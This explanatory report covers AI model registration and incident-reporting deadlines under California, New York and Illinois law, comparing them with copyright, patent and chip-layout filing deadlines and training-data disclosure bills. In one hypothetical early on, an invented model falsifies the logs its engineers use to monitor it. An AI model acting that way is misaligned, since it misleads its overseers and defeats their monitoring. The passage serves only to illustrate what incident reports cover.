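# Post-release registration and reporting requirements for AI models

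## What must be registered or reported, and what counts as a release?

Post-release registration and reporting requirements legally oblige the developer of an AI model to give an authority or the public certain information about the model by a set time. Legislators have aimed them mainly at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues complained that governments had to rely on whatever information developers volunteered about these models. California enacted a frontier-model law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

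Drafters of a registration or reporting requirement must decide when filings are due. A deadline set at a fixed period after release, such as 30 or 90 days, is only as clear as the definition of "release". It also doesn't work for some filings, such as accident reports, because an accident can happen a year after release.

### Four different duties

Take an invented company, Northmoor, which earned $800 million last year and is training a model called Curlew.

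Northmoor's first filing is a developer registration, which gives an authority the company's identity, ownership and contacts. A company needs only one, however many models it builds. New York will require one from every "large frontier developer" operating in the state, meaning a developer of frontier models whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the National Law Review, such a company files a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services and renews it every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the reported details change materially.

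Model registration is a filing about Curlew itself. McKernon and colleagues propose a national database in which each entry would list a model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its general architecture, its security measures and the results of any tests. Their proposal doesn't include a licence requirement, so the authority would learn that Curlew exists and what it can do, but would gain no power to forbid it.

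When Northmoor opens Curlew to customers, it also publishes a transparency report for the public, covering the model's uses, limits and risk assessments. Developers already publish long documents of this kind, called "system cards" or "model cards", and California accepts those if they contain the required items.

Five months later, Northmoor's engineers discover that Curlew has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company must now file an incident report, which is a notice to an authority that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm or escaped its developer's controls.

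American regulators of food and medical devices keep similar filings separate. As McKernon and colleagues describe the system, food facilities give the Food and Drug Administration their names, addresses and contacts. Makers of medical devices enter each product's identifier, model and version in one database, and a separate database collects reports of adverse events. The separation matters because a company can fully meet one requirement without giving the regulator the information covered by the others. An official who has only Northmoor's developer registration knows whom to contact but does not know that Curlew exists.

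### The six elements of a deadline

A complete deadline specifies who must file, which event starts the time limit (the trigger), how long the filer then has (the reporting window), what the filing contains, who receives it, and what happens to a developer that misses the deadline. In the table below, the first column is based on the National Law Review's coverage of New York, the second on the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, and the last two on the statute as printed in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

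| | Developer registration (New York) | Model registration (proposal) | Transparency report (California) | Incident report (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Large frontier developers operating in the state | Developers of qualifying frontier models | Frontier developers, with more content from large ones | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | A calendar date, then renewal, a model's change of owner or a material change | Public deployment | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Discovery of the incident |
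| Window | First filing by 1 January 2027 | None: file beforehand | None: publish beforehand or at the same time | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Content | Disclosure statement | Size, compute, data, architecture, security, test results | Release date, languages, uses, restrictions; from large developers, summaries of risk assessments | Date, short description, why it qualifies, whether internal use was involved |
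| Recipient | Department of Financial Services | National government | The public, on the developer's website | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Consequence | $1,000 a day for specified failures, after notice and a hearing | Fine set as a share of annual turnover; users must check that a model is registered | Civil penalty, enforced by the Attorney General | Civil penalty, enforced by the Attorney General |

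Two of these duties require the developer to act before the trigger or at the same moment, so they have no reporting window. Anyone can read a transparency report, except for passages the developer has redacted for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

The event that starts a deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, is a good test case. According to its *System Card* (2026), staff began using a first early version on 24 February 2026. The card is dated 7 April and accompanied a release to a small number of partners. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available.

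A rule that gives developers longer to file can still require an earlier filing if it counts from an earlier event. Under a hypothetical rule allowing 30 days from first internal use, Anthropic's filing on Mythos Preview would have been due on 26 March. If the rule instead required filing on the day a partner or customer got access, the filing would have been due on 7 April. A rule allowing a week from general availability would never have required Anthropic to file anything about the model.

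### Five stages of release

A politician could describe any of those three rules as "reporting after release". Frontier models tend to reach people in stages, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through several stages within a few weeks in 2026.

The first stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff put the model to work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, gives no exact date for this and says only that the company rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was already describing results from the company's own tests on 7 August. If "release" meant first internal use, the date would therefore fall in August or earlier, and only OpenAI could say exactly when. Outsiders cannot easily check when this earliest trigger is met, which is a practical weakness.

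OpenAI gave selected partners access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, an OpenAI access programme.

The next stage is usually a public preview, in which anyone may try a version that the developer labels unfinished. Astra had no stage under that name, so counting the public preview as the release gives no release date for Astra. The word "preview" also doesn't reliably indicate public access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview" for a group of launch partners and over 40 other organisations.

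General availability means that any ordinary customer can use the model. For Astra, the date depends on which customers and products count. A day after launch, the rollout had reached subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, but Notebookcheck reported that they could use Astra only in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and Codex, a software development tool. To use it in the ordinary chat window, they needed the more expensive Pro plan. About a week after launch, OpenAI listed the model as available in Work, Codex and its API, which other companies use to build on the model, with access off by default for enterprise accounts. A lawyer could therefore defend either 4 September or a day in the following week as the date of general availability.

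Astra has no date for the last stage, publication of its weights (the numbers learned in training), because OpenAI has offered the model only as a service.

The readings of "release" that date Astra's from the start of its launch or later are only about a week apart, a difference that would be trivial with a 30-day window. Counting internal use as the release instead of the launch moves the date by weeks. For Mythos Preview, that choice determines whether a duty exists at all.

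The California Legislature used "deploy" instead of "release", and defined it as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model does not count. Assuming both models are large enough for the law to cover, Astra's deployment date would be 3 September and Mythos Preview's would be 7 April. Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, for evaluation, but this did not count as deployment under California's definition.

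The exception leaves a grey area. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of "alpha testers". Whatever the group is called, its members are evaluating the model if they mainly probe it, but OpenAI has deployed it to them if they mainly use it to secure their own systems.

California does cover internal use, but through scheduled reports. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to the National Law Review, current New York guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter. If that guidance had applied to Mythos Preview, an assessment made in late February might not have reached the state until 30 April, more than three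 weeks after partners got the model.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Astra and Mythos Preview are both hosted models. Users send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner and never receive a copy of the model. Project Glasswing partners accessed Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A developer that hosts its model can widen access step by step and can shut it off. For example, according to the announcements listed on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, a successor model, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time. Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on the model and gave its approval.

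The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them. The stages after internal use may then all happen on the same day, with partners, customers and the public getting the same file, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Publishing weights is plainly deployment under California's definition, since it makes a model available for copying and modification. People who download the weights can also train them further, which produces a derivative model.

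### Compute thresholds and modified models

A registration duty also needs a rule for which models it covers. California and New York both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. With 20,000 such chips running together, Northmoor would reach it in 58 days.

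Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which California's legislators evidently value. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. But compute measures the effort that went into a model, and only indirectly what the model can do. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

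The count of training operations includes later work on the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). If Northmoor trains Curlew with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and then uses another 0.2 × 10^26 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and Curlew becomes a frontier model in law.

Whether a modified model counts as a new one is harder to calculate. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but in effect a large frontier developer decides what is substantial, and explains how in its published safety framework. Product names are little help. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the latest update for Mythos Preview on its product page, but in the model's system card it describes Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work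 in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners.

An authority that registers sets of weights would hold one entry for that pair, while an authority that registers products would hold two. Two entries mean more paperwork, but they record a difference in who can get which kind of help, which matters for misuse. McKernon and colleagues suggest grouping models into families, collecting full information only for the most capable members, and having developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Developers would then report a gradual change at the next check, even if no one had ruled that the model was new.

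It can also be unclear who must report a derivative model. Suppose someone downloads the weights of another developer's model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes them with a thousandth as much computation. On a plain reading of California's definitions, the original training run counts towards the derivative's total, so the derivative is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold, and the person who fine-tuned the model used far less. The derivative may therefore be a frontier model for which nobody has to publish a transparency report.

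## What do copyright and patent deadlines show about registering after release?

American law already lets creators of some products release them first and file with the government later. The owner of a computer program has three months after publication to register it and keep every legal remedy for infringement. An inventor has a year after disclosing an invention to apply for a patent, and a chip maker has two years to register a chip's layout. Legislators could cite any of these rules as a precedent for requiring developers to register AI models within a fixed period after release. But people meet these deadlines because late filers lose legal protection, and an AI developer loses little by staying out of a safety registry.

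### Copyright registration

Copyright in a program begins when the author writes the code, without any filing. Registration is voluntary under the chapter of the federal statute reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*. An owner may register at any time while the copyright lasts by sending the Office an application, a fee and a copy of the work (the deposit). Owners who never register keep their copyright but have weaker means of enforcing it.

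The owner of a "United States work", which mostly means one first published in the country, cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has either registered the work or refused to. Courts used to disagree about whether an owner could sue as soon as the application was in, but the U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC* (2019). Fourth Estate, a news organisation, had licensed articles to a news website, which cancelled the agreement and kept the articles up. Fourth Estate applied for registration and sued before the Office had acted. The justices ruled unanimously that it had sued too early. An owner who obtains registration can still recover for copying that happened before it. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com*, the Office was taking six months on average to process an application at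 the time of the case.

The three-month deadline affects how much an owner can win. In an American copyright suit, the owner can normally claim actual damages for losses the copying caused, plus the copier's profits. The owner can instead choose statutory damages, which the court sets without proof of loss, usually between $750 and $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. The court can also order the copier to pay the owner's legal fees. If the copying began before registration, the owner can seek statutory damages and legal fees only if the work was registered within three months of first publication.

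Congress designed the rule as an incentive. In its report on the bill that became the 1976 Copyright Act, reprinted in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the House committee wrote that registration was useful to the public but would no longer be compulsory, and "should therefore be induced in some practical way". It added the three-month grace period for news and sudden hits, which people may copy before the owner has a reasonable chance to register.

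If a copyright owner registers within five years of first publication, a court must presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true, unless the other side shows otherwise. If the owner registers later, the judge decides how much weight the certificate deserves. The owner can still rely on the certificate to sue and claim damages if the application contained a mistake, unless the owner knew about the mistake and the Copyright Office would have refused registration because of it.

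### A worked example

Suppose a small American company publishes a program on 1 March and a competitor starts copying it on 1 April. The company's three months end on 1 June. The table shows what the company can claim from the competitor if it registers on 20 May and if it registers on 20 June.

| | Registers on 20 May | Registers on 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Yes, once the Office has acted | Yes, once the Office has acted |
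| Court order to stop the copying | Yes | Yes |
| Actual damages and the copier's profits | Yes | Yes |
| Statutory damages instead | Yes | No |
| Legal fees | Yes, if the court agrees | No |
| Presumption that the copyright is valid | Yes | Yes |

Suppose that the company lost $4,000 in sales, the competitor made another $3,000 in profit, and a lawsuit would cost $60,000. With the June registration, the company can recover at most $7,000, which is $53,000 less than the lawsuit would cost. With the May registration, it can ask for up to $30,000, or $150,000 if the copying was wilful, and the court may also order the competitor to pay the company's legal fees. Because the company registered 19 days late, a lawsuit that would have been worth bringing probably no longer is.

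The June registration still lets the company claim everything in the table from another firm that starts copying the program on 1 July. But the company can't claim statutory damages from the original competitor for copies made after 20 June, at least in the western states. The federal appeals court there held in *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008) that a continuing series of similar infringements starts with its first act.

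The relevant date for these deadlines is the day the Office has received an acceptable application, deposit and fee. A company whose papers arrive on 20 May therefore meets the deadline even if an official doesn't open them until November.

### Deposits and preregistration

The same statute sets another three-month deadline, enforced by fines. Whoever publishes a work in the United States must send two copies of the best edition to the Copyright Office, for the use of the Library of Congress, within three months of publication. Missing the deadline does not affect the copyright. The publisher can be fined only if it fails to send the copies within three months of a written demand from the Office. The fine is up to $250 for each work plus the price of the copies, or up to $290 for a $20 book. A publisher that refuses wilfully or repeatedly owes another $2,500.

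In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington found this demand unconstitutional as the Office had applied it to Valancourt, a small Virginia publisher that prints old and neglected fiction to order. The Office had demanded copies of hundreds of its books. The government argued in part that the copies were a fair exchange for copyright. The court disagreed because Valancourt already had its copyrights and would get nothing extra by complying. It ruled that the government was taking private property without paying for it. An AI registry that requires only a description of a model demands much less. But if an American authority demanded a copy of a model's weights and offered the developer nothing in return, it could expect a similar challenge.

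A registration deposit can also expose trade secrets, so the Copyright Office lets software owners withhold some of their code. It normally asks for the first and last 25 pages of source code, the human-readable form of a program. If those pages contain trade secrets, the owner may black out the secret parts, as long as less than half is hidden and the rest shows an appreciable amount of original code. Alternatively, the owner may send only the first and last ten pages with nothing blacked out. The Office can then identify the program without holding enough code for anyone to rebuild it.

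Owners can also file before publication, through a provisional step called preregistration. Congress created it in 2005 for kinds of work that people have often copied before release, which in practice include films, music and software. The owner must then complete a full registration no later than three months after publication or one month after learning of an infringement, whichever comes first. If the company in the example had preregistered its program and discovered the copying on 5 April, its deadline would have moved from 1 June to 5 May. Missing this deadline has a harsher consequence than losing statutory damages, since a court must dismiss any suit over copying that began before publication or within two months after it.

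Similarly, the owner of a live broadcast can warn a likely infringer at least 48 hours beforehand and then register within three months afterward. Until 1997 the owner had to give the warning between ten and thirty days ahead. In both cases the owner files something short before release, when it is most useful, and completes the full paperwork later.

### Patents and chip layouts

Patent law is harsher, since an inventor who files too late gets no patent at all. Section 102 of the US patent statute gives inventors one year to apply after they disclose an invention. After that, their own disclosure counts as prior art, the earlier knowledge an invention is compared with to decide whether it is new. The grace period also doesn't help if someone else independently publishes the same idea before the inventor discloses it or applies.

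European patent law has almost no grace period for filing after an invention becomes public. Under the European Patent Convention, anything made public before the filing date counts against the application, including the inventor's own conference talk. The exceptions cover only disclosures in the previous six months that came from an evident abuse, such as a breach of confidence, or from a display at an officially recognised international exhibition.

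Suppose Northmoor, the invented AI company, describes a patentable method for cooling its computers in a paper published on 1 March 2026. It can apply for an American patent until 1 March 2027, but it had to apply for a European one before the paper came out. A company that wants both patents has to meet the European deadline, so the one-year American grace period is of little use to it. AI developers could face the same problem if one large market required a filing before release and another allowed 90 days after it.

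It isn't always obvious when the one-year US grace period for patent applications starts. Helsinn, a Swiss drug company, developed a treatment for nausea from chemotherapy. In 2001 it agreed to supply the drug to MGI Pharma, an American distributor, which had to keep Helsinn's information confidential. The companies announced the deal but not the doses. Helsinn first applied for a patent in January 2003, almost two years later. When the generic drug maker Teva wanted to sell its own version, Helsinn sued. Teva argued that the patent was invalid because the invention had been on sale for more than a year before the application.

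The Supreme Court agreed with Teva in *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019). Congress had recently rewritten the statute to refer to inventions "on sale, or otherwise available to the public", and Helsinn argued that a secret sale does not make an invention available to the public. The justices replied that "on sale" had a settled meaning that already covered secret sales, and that Congress had kept the phrase. A drafter who reuses a word like "release" or "sale" from an older law may therefore also adopt decades of court decisions about its meaning.

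*Helsinn* also shows that a confidential event is a workable trigger for a deadline only if someone can find out about it. Teva stood to profit from defeating the patent, and the lawsuit let it demand Helsinn's documents. If Northmoor lets one bank use its model Curlew under a confidentiality agreement, and the law counts that as a release, no competitor profits from proving the date.

Chip layouts, which American law calls mask works, have a longer deadline and an equally severe penalty. According to GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protection starts automatically when a company first exploits the layout commercially anywhere in the world, or when it registers the layout if that comes earlier. Protection ends unless the company applies for registration within two years of the first commercial use. If a chip first went on sale on 1 March 2026, the company would have to apply by 1 March 2028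 to keep its protection, which would then last until the end of 2036.

As with copyright, the owner can sue only after the Office has issued or refused a certificate. But if the Office hasn't issued one within four months of the application, the law treats the application as refused, and the applicant can go to court. Without such a provision, a slow authority can leave a company that filed on time no better off than one that didn't file.

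### Remedies, rights and fines

The deadlines differ more in what a late filer loses than in their length.

| Filing | Trigger | Time allowed | Cost of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright registration | First publication | 3 months | A remedy: statutory damages and legal fees for copying that has already begun |
| Copyright registration | First publication | 5 years | An advantage in court: the presumption that the copyright is valid |
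| US patent application | The inventor's disclosure or sale, even a confidential sale | 1 year | A right: the patent |
| European patent application | Public disclosure | None, with narrow exceptions | A right: the patent |
| Chip layout registration | First commercial use anywhere | 2 years | A right: all further protection |
| Copies for the Library of Congress | First publication, then a written demand | 3 months, then 3 more | A fine |

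The Copyright Office doesn't have to look for owners who failed to register, because the people they sue have a reason to point out a missed deadline. If the company in the worked example sues over the April copying and asks for statutory damages, the competitor's lawyer will check the registration date and tell the judge. No opposing party does this for the Library of Congress, so an official has to notice that a book is missing, write to the publisher and wait for a response.

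The size of the loss also affects what people do after the deadline. A copyright owner who has missed the three months usually still has a reason to register, because registration is needed to sue at all and to have full remedies against the next copier, but an inventor who is a month too late has no reason to file. If a deadline is meant to get information into a public record, taking away the whole right is a clumsy penalty because it removes the reason to file late. A daily fine, like New York's $1,000 a day for large AI developers, still gives a late developer a reason to file, provided that somebody notices the missing filing.

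### The dispute over formalities

Copyright lawyers call registration, deposit and the © notice "formalities", and they have long argued about how much should depend on them. Under American law before March 1989, a publisher that left the notice off its copies could lose the copyright. It could keep it if only a few copies lacked the notice, or if it registered within five years and made a reasonable effort to add the notice to copies not yet distributed.

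The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids this. Under Article 5(2), the enjoyment and exercise of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". When the United States joined, Congress made the copyright notice on copies optional by changing "shall" to "may" in the statute. It also stopped requiring registration before a suit over works from other Berne countries, but kept the requirement for American works. The three-month rule still applies to both foreign and American works. The usual defence of this rule is that Berne doesn't require countries to offer statutory damages or legal fees, so a country that offers them may attach conditions.

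Christopher Sprigman, a law professor, argued in *Reform(aliz)ing Copyright* (2004) that abandoning strict formalities was a mistake. Under the old system, owners registered, marked and renewed the works they cared about, and everything else soon became free for others to use. Automatic copyright restricts the use of a huge number of works whose owners may have no interest in them and may be impossible to find. Sprigman proposed a system that he thought Berne would allow. Owners who skipped the formalities would keep their copyright, but anyone could use the work for a small preset fee, roughly equal to what complying would have cost.

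The main objection is that formalities punish people who don't know the rules or can't afford to follow them. A photographer may take thousands of saleable pictures a year and, unlike a film studio, usually has no legal department to register them. The argument continues in Congress. In October, Lidgett (2026), in *House Bill Looks To Ease Copyright Process For Visual Artists*, reported on a bill that would make registration simpler and cheaper for visual artists.

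The Berne Convention protects authors' rights in their works and doesn't stop a government from requiring safety filings from AI developers. But the complaint about burden also applies to those filings. A frontier developer can assign a team to the paperwork, while someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home is more like the photographer and has no such team.

### Would the same incentives work for AI models?

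Northmoor can sell access to Curlew and sue a competitor that steals the weights, whether or not the model is in a safety registry. To copy the mechanism of copyright law, a legislature would have to create a benefit and withhold it from developers that don't file. For example, it could require the government to buy AI services only from registered developers, or give those developers a defence in certain lawsuits. The registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues would make users check a model's registration, so a developer that didn't register could, in effect, lose customers.

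Such a benefit encourages registration only if the developer values it. Northmoor would probably register to keep a large government contract, but a legal defence is little incentive to a company that doesn't expect to be sued. A developer that gives its weights away may have no customers or contracts to lose. The benefit also must not be so large that small developers can't survive without it, because registration would then be, in effect, a licence.

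A more serious problem, even with a well-chosen benefit, is that other people bear much of the harm from a late AI filing. If the company in the worked example registers its program late, it loses money and the competitor gains. If an inventor misses the patent deadline, everybody else may use the invention for free. The law can let owners decide whether to file on time because they bear most of the loss. But suppose that Curlew is good at breaking into hospital computers and Northmoor registers it two months late. The hospitals have lost two months in which the authority could have warned them, and taking a benefit away from Northmoor afterwards can't restore that time.

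Unregistered copyrights harm outsiders too, so this contrast is not exact. Someone who wants to reprint an old photograph may never find its owner, which is a large part of Sprigman's case. The House committee also called registration important to "the public at large". Still, the reprinter usually loses only an opportunity, so a legislature can tolerate many unregistered photographs more easily than a few unregistered models with dangerous abilities.

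The lengths of these deadlines are also poor guides for AI. Congress chose three months to give owners of suddenly popular works a fair chance to register before they lost a remedy for copying. That period is based on what is reasonable for the filer. An AI deadline also has to reflect how long an authority can safely go without the information, and nobody considered this when setting the deadlines for novels, drugs or chips.

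### Training-data notices

Some members of Congress have proposed bills that would require AI developers to file with the Copyright Office by a fixed deadline before releasing a model. The bills concern the books, songs and pictures used to train the model, not its safety, but they are an example of a proposed national filing requirement for AI models.

Adam Schiff, then a U.S. congressman from California, introduced the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* in April of that year. It would have required anyone who created or significantly altered a training dataset to send the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in it. The summary would have been due at least 30 days before a system using the dataset became available to consumers or, for systems already on the market, within 30 days after the law took effect. The minimum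 penalty was $5,000.

Schiff, now a senator, and John Curtis of Utah introduced a successor in the U.S. Congress in February 2026, the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act. It keeps the 30-day period but changes the event that sets the deadline. The notice would be due 30 days before a developer first uses a model commercially, even inside its own organisation, or releases it, free or paid, to the public or any third party. TheWrap's *Adam Schiff's Proposed Bill Would Require Tech Companies to Disclose Copyrighted Works* lists SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild and the Recording Industry Association of America among the supporters, and notes that the bill would not make developers pay for licences.

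The new trigger would have made a difference for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to partners, on 7 April 2026. The 2024 bill would have required notice only if the model later reached consumers in some product. Under the CLEAR Act, the partner release alone would have made notice due by 8 March. If the staff's use of the model from 24 February counted as commercial, notice would have been due by 25 January, 30 days before that use began.

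Both bills could require developers to file before the rules for filing exist. The 2024 bill gave the Register 180 days to write the rules but gave developers of existing systems only 30 days to file, so they might have had to file five months before learning what the notice should look like. The CLEAR Act fixes this for older models by starting their 30 days when the Register issues the rules. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment and the Register would have up to 180 more days to issue the rules, so developers would have up to 390 days after enactment to file for those models. The fix doesn't cover new models. A developer releasing one on the day the law took effect would need to have filed 30 days earlier, before the law was in force and possibly before there was a form to fill in.

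The CLEAR Act covers only registered works, apart from certain old sound recordings. This gives authors another reason to register, as the three-month rule does. But the notices would omit a French novelist who has never registered a work in the United States. Opponents of formalities dislike this kind of result. The bill sets no minimum size for developers, so a hobbyist would face the same deadline as OpenAI. Someone who fine-tuned a small model on a few registered novels would have to file a notice 30 days before posting it online.

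Registering a copyright helps the owner in court, but filing a training-data notice may leave a developer worse off, because it gives potential plaintiffs a list of works to sue over. How much this matters depends on whether training on copyrighted works without permission is legal, which the courts haven't settled. Giella (2026) reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the White House believes such training is lawful but wants judges to decide, and that the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in September.

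The CLEAR Act would therefore need strong penalties, but its fines are weak. A court could fine a developer at least $5,000 for each failure to file, up to $2.5 million a year. That cap is about 0.3% of annual revenue for Northmoor, which takes in $800 million. The fines would go to the Copyright Office, not to the author. An injunction could hurt the developer more, because a court could order it to stop using the work to train or release models until it files. If the developer had to take a hosted model offline to comply, it would lose sales from that model until it filed.

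Enforcement would depend on authors, who could sue over a missing notice and ask for their legal fees. But an author can't sue until she knows that a developer used her book, which she would have learned from the notice, so the developers with the most to hide would be the hardest to catch.

Another bill, the TRAIN Act, would let a copyright owner get a subpoena for a developer's training records if she swore to a good-faith belief that the developer had trained on her work, according to the National Law Review's *TRAIN Act Targets Transparency in Generative AI Training Practices* (2026). If the developer didn't comply, the court could presume that it had used the work, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. An owner who sought a subpoena in bad faith would risk sanctions. The bill has no registry or fixed filing date, but it resembles copyright deadlines more than the CLEAR Act's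 fines do, because a developer that withheld its records would weaken its own position in a lawsuit.

None of these bills is law. AGORA lists the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* as defunct. The CLEAR Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and at the end of August 2026 the legislation tracker PolicyRisk still showed one co-sponsor and no roll-call vote. In late November, Giella cited a new Congressional Research Service report that found courts and officials applying existing copyright doctrine to AI, without an AI-specific statute. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

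## When do AI laws require developers to register or document a model?

Most AI laws that cover frontier models require developers to document a model by the day they release it. California, New York and Illinois set this deadline for transparency reports, and a European code of practice sets the same deadline for a longer report to regulators. The European Union also expects developers to give notice of the largest models while they are still in training, and Chinese officials vet chatbots before the public can use them. Few laws require a filing within a fixed number of days after release. China requires one for algorithms, but its procedure for generative AI comes earlier and matters more.

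### Developer registration in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027 through a state portal with DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened the portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

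Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, so the deadline does not depend on release. If a hypothetical company, Northmoor, trains its model Curlew in New York, it must register before training starts, even if it never sells the model.

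The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and three contacts. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50% or more. The statute doesn't require the statement to include anything about the company's models. DIGIT will publish the names of the companies that have filed, so a New Yorker will be able to see from the list that Northmoor is a large frontier developer, but not that Curlew exists.

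DIGIT could probably change this without new legislation. The legislature let it decide what other information the statement must contain and let it consider further reporting requirements by rule. If DIGIT added a question about model names to the form, the register of companies would also serve as a rough register of models.

The Act requires developers to renew their filing every two years, or earlier if the reported facts change materially. It sets no deadline for an early renewal, so if an investor buys 6% of Northmoor in March 2027, a cautious lawyer would file straight away.

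The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The Act has no grace period for such a company, even though its 2027 accounts will probably not be final by then.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.05% of Northmoor's revenue. Registered companies also share the cost of running DIGIT, but a company can't avoid its share by not registering, because DIGIT can charge it the unpaid amount on top of the daily penalty.

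The Attorney General can seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document. A disclosure statement is arguably such a document, though a company could reply that the legislature set a separate, smaller penalty for failing to register. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against companies that don't register. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she was still hiring for it.

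Illinois will also require developers to register under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists registration among the law's main duties. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency by 1 January 2027, the date New York's requirement also starts. California's SB 53 has no developer register.

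### Transparency reports in three states

New York and Illinois follow California in requiring the transparency report before or at deployment. California and New York require every frontier developer to publish basic items, such as the model's languages and intended uses, but these don't show whether the model is dangerous. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks.

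The revenue test misses developers that have a lot of funding but little revenue. A start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors but had hardly any sales could afford to train a model as capable as Curlew. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so its transparency report could omit risk altogether, and it would not have to register in New York. It also wouldn't face the Attorney General's civil penalties under the RAISE Act, which apply only to large frontier developers.

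California's SB 53 sets the same limit on penalties, $1 million for each violation. The state's Attorney General enforces them, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

A large developer's risk summaries depend on its own safety framework, the published document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. New York and California list the same contents for transparency reports, but their framework requirements differ, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes both the reports and the frameworks as identical. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as testing and the security of model weights, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York officials would therefore find it somewhat easier to object to a vague framework. A new state-backed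 research centre at Binghamton University will help them by reviewing the companies' frameworks with DIGIT, according to The Paypers.

The framework has a later deadline than the report. In both states, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Suppose Northmoor relaxes its rules for biological risks on 1 June and deploys Curlew on 5 June. The transparency report is due by 5 June and must summarise the assessments Northmoor made under its framework, but Northmoor could wait until 1 July to publish the relaxed rules. For almost four weeks, readers might compare the report with a standard the company had already dropped.

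Illinois follows the same basic design but adds some checks. A developer must publish its report before or at deployment, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes contents much like those in the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the summaries must also be machine-readable, so that others can more easily verify a developer's claims about its model. A researcher could write a program to compare the results in many developers' reports.

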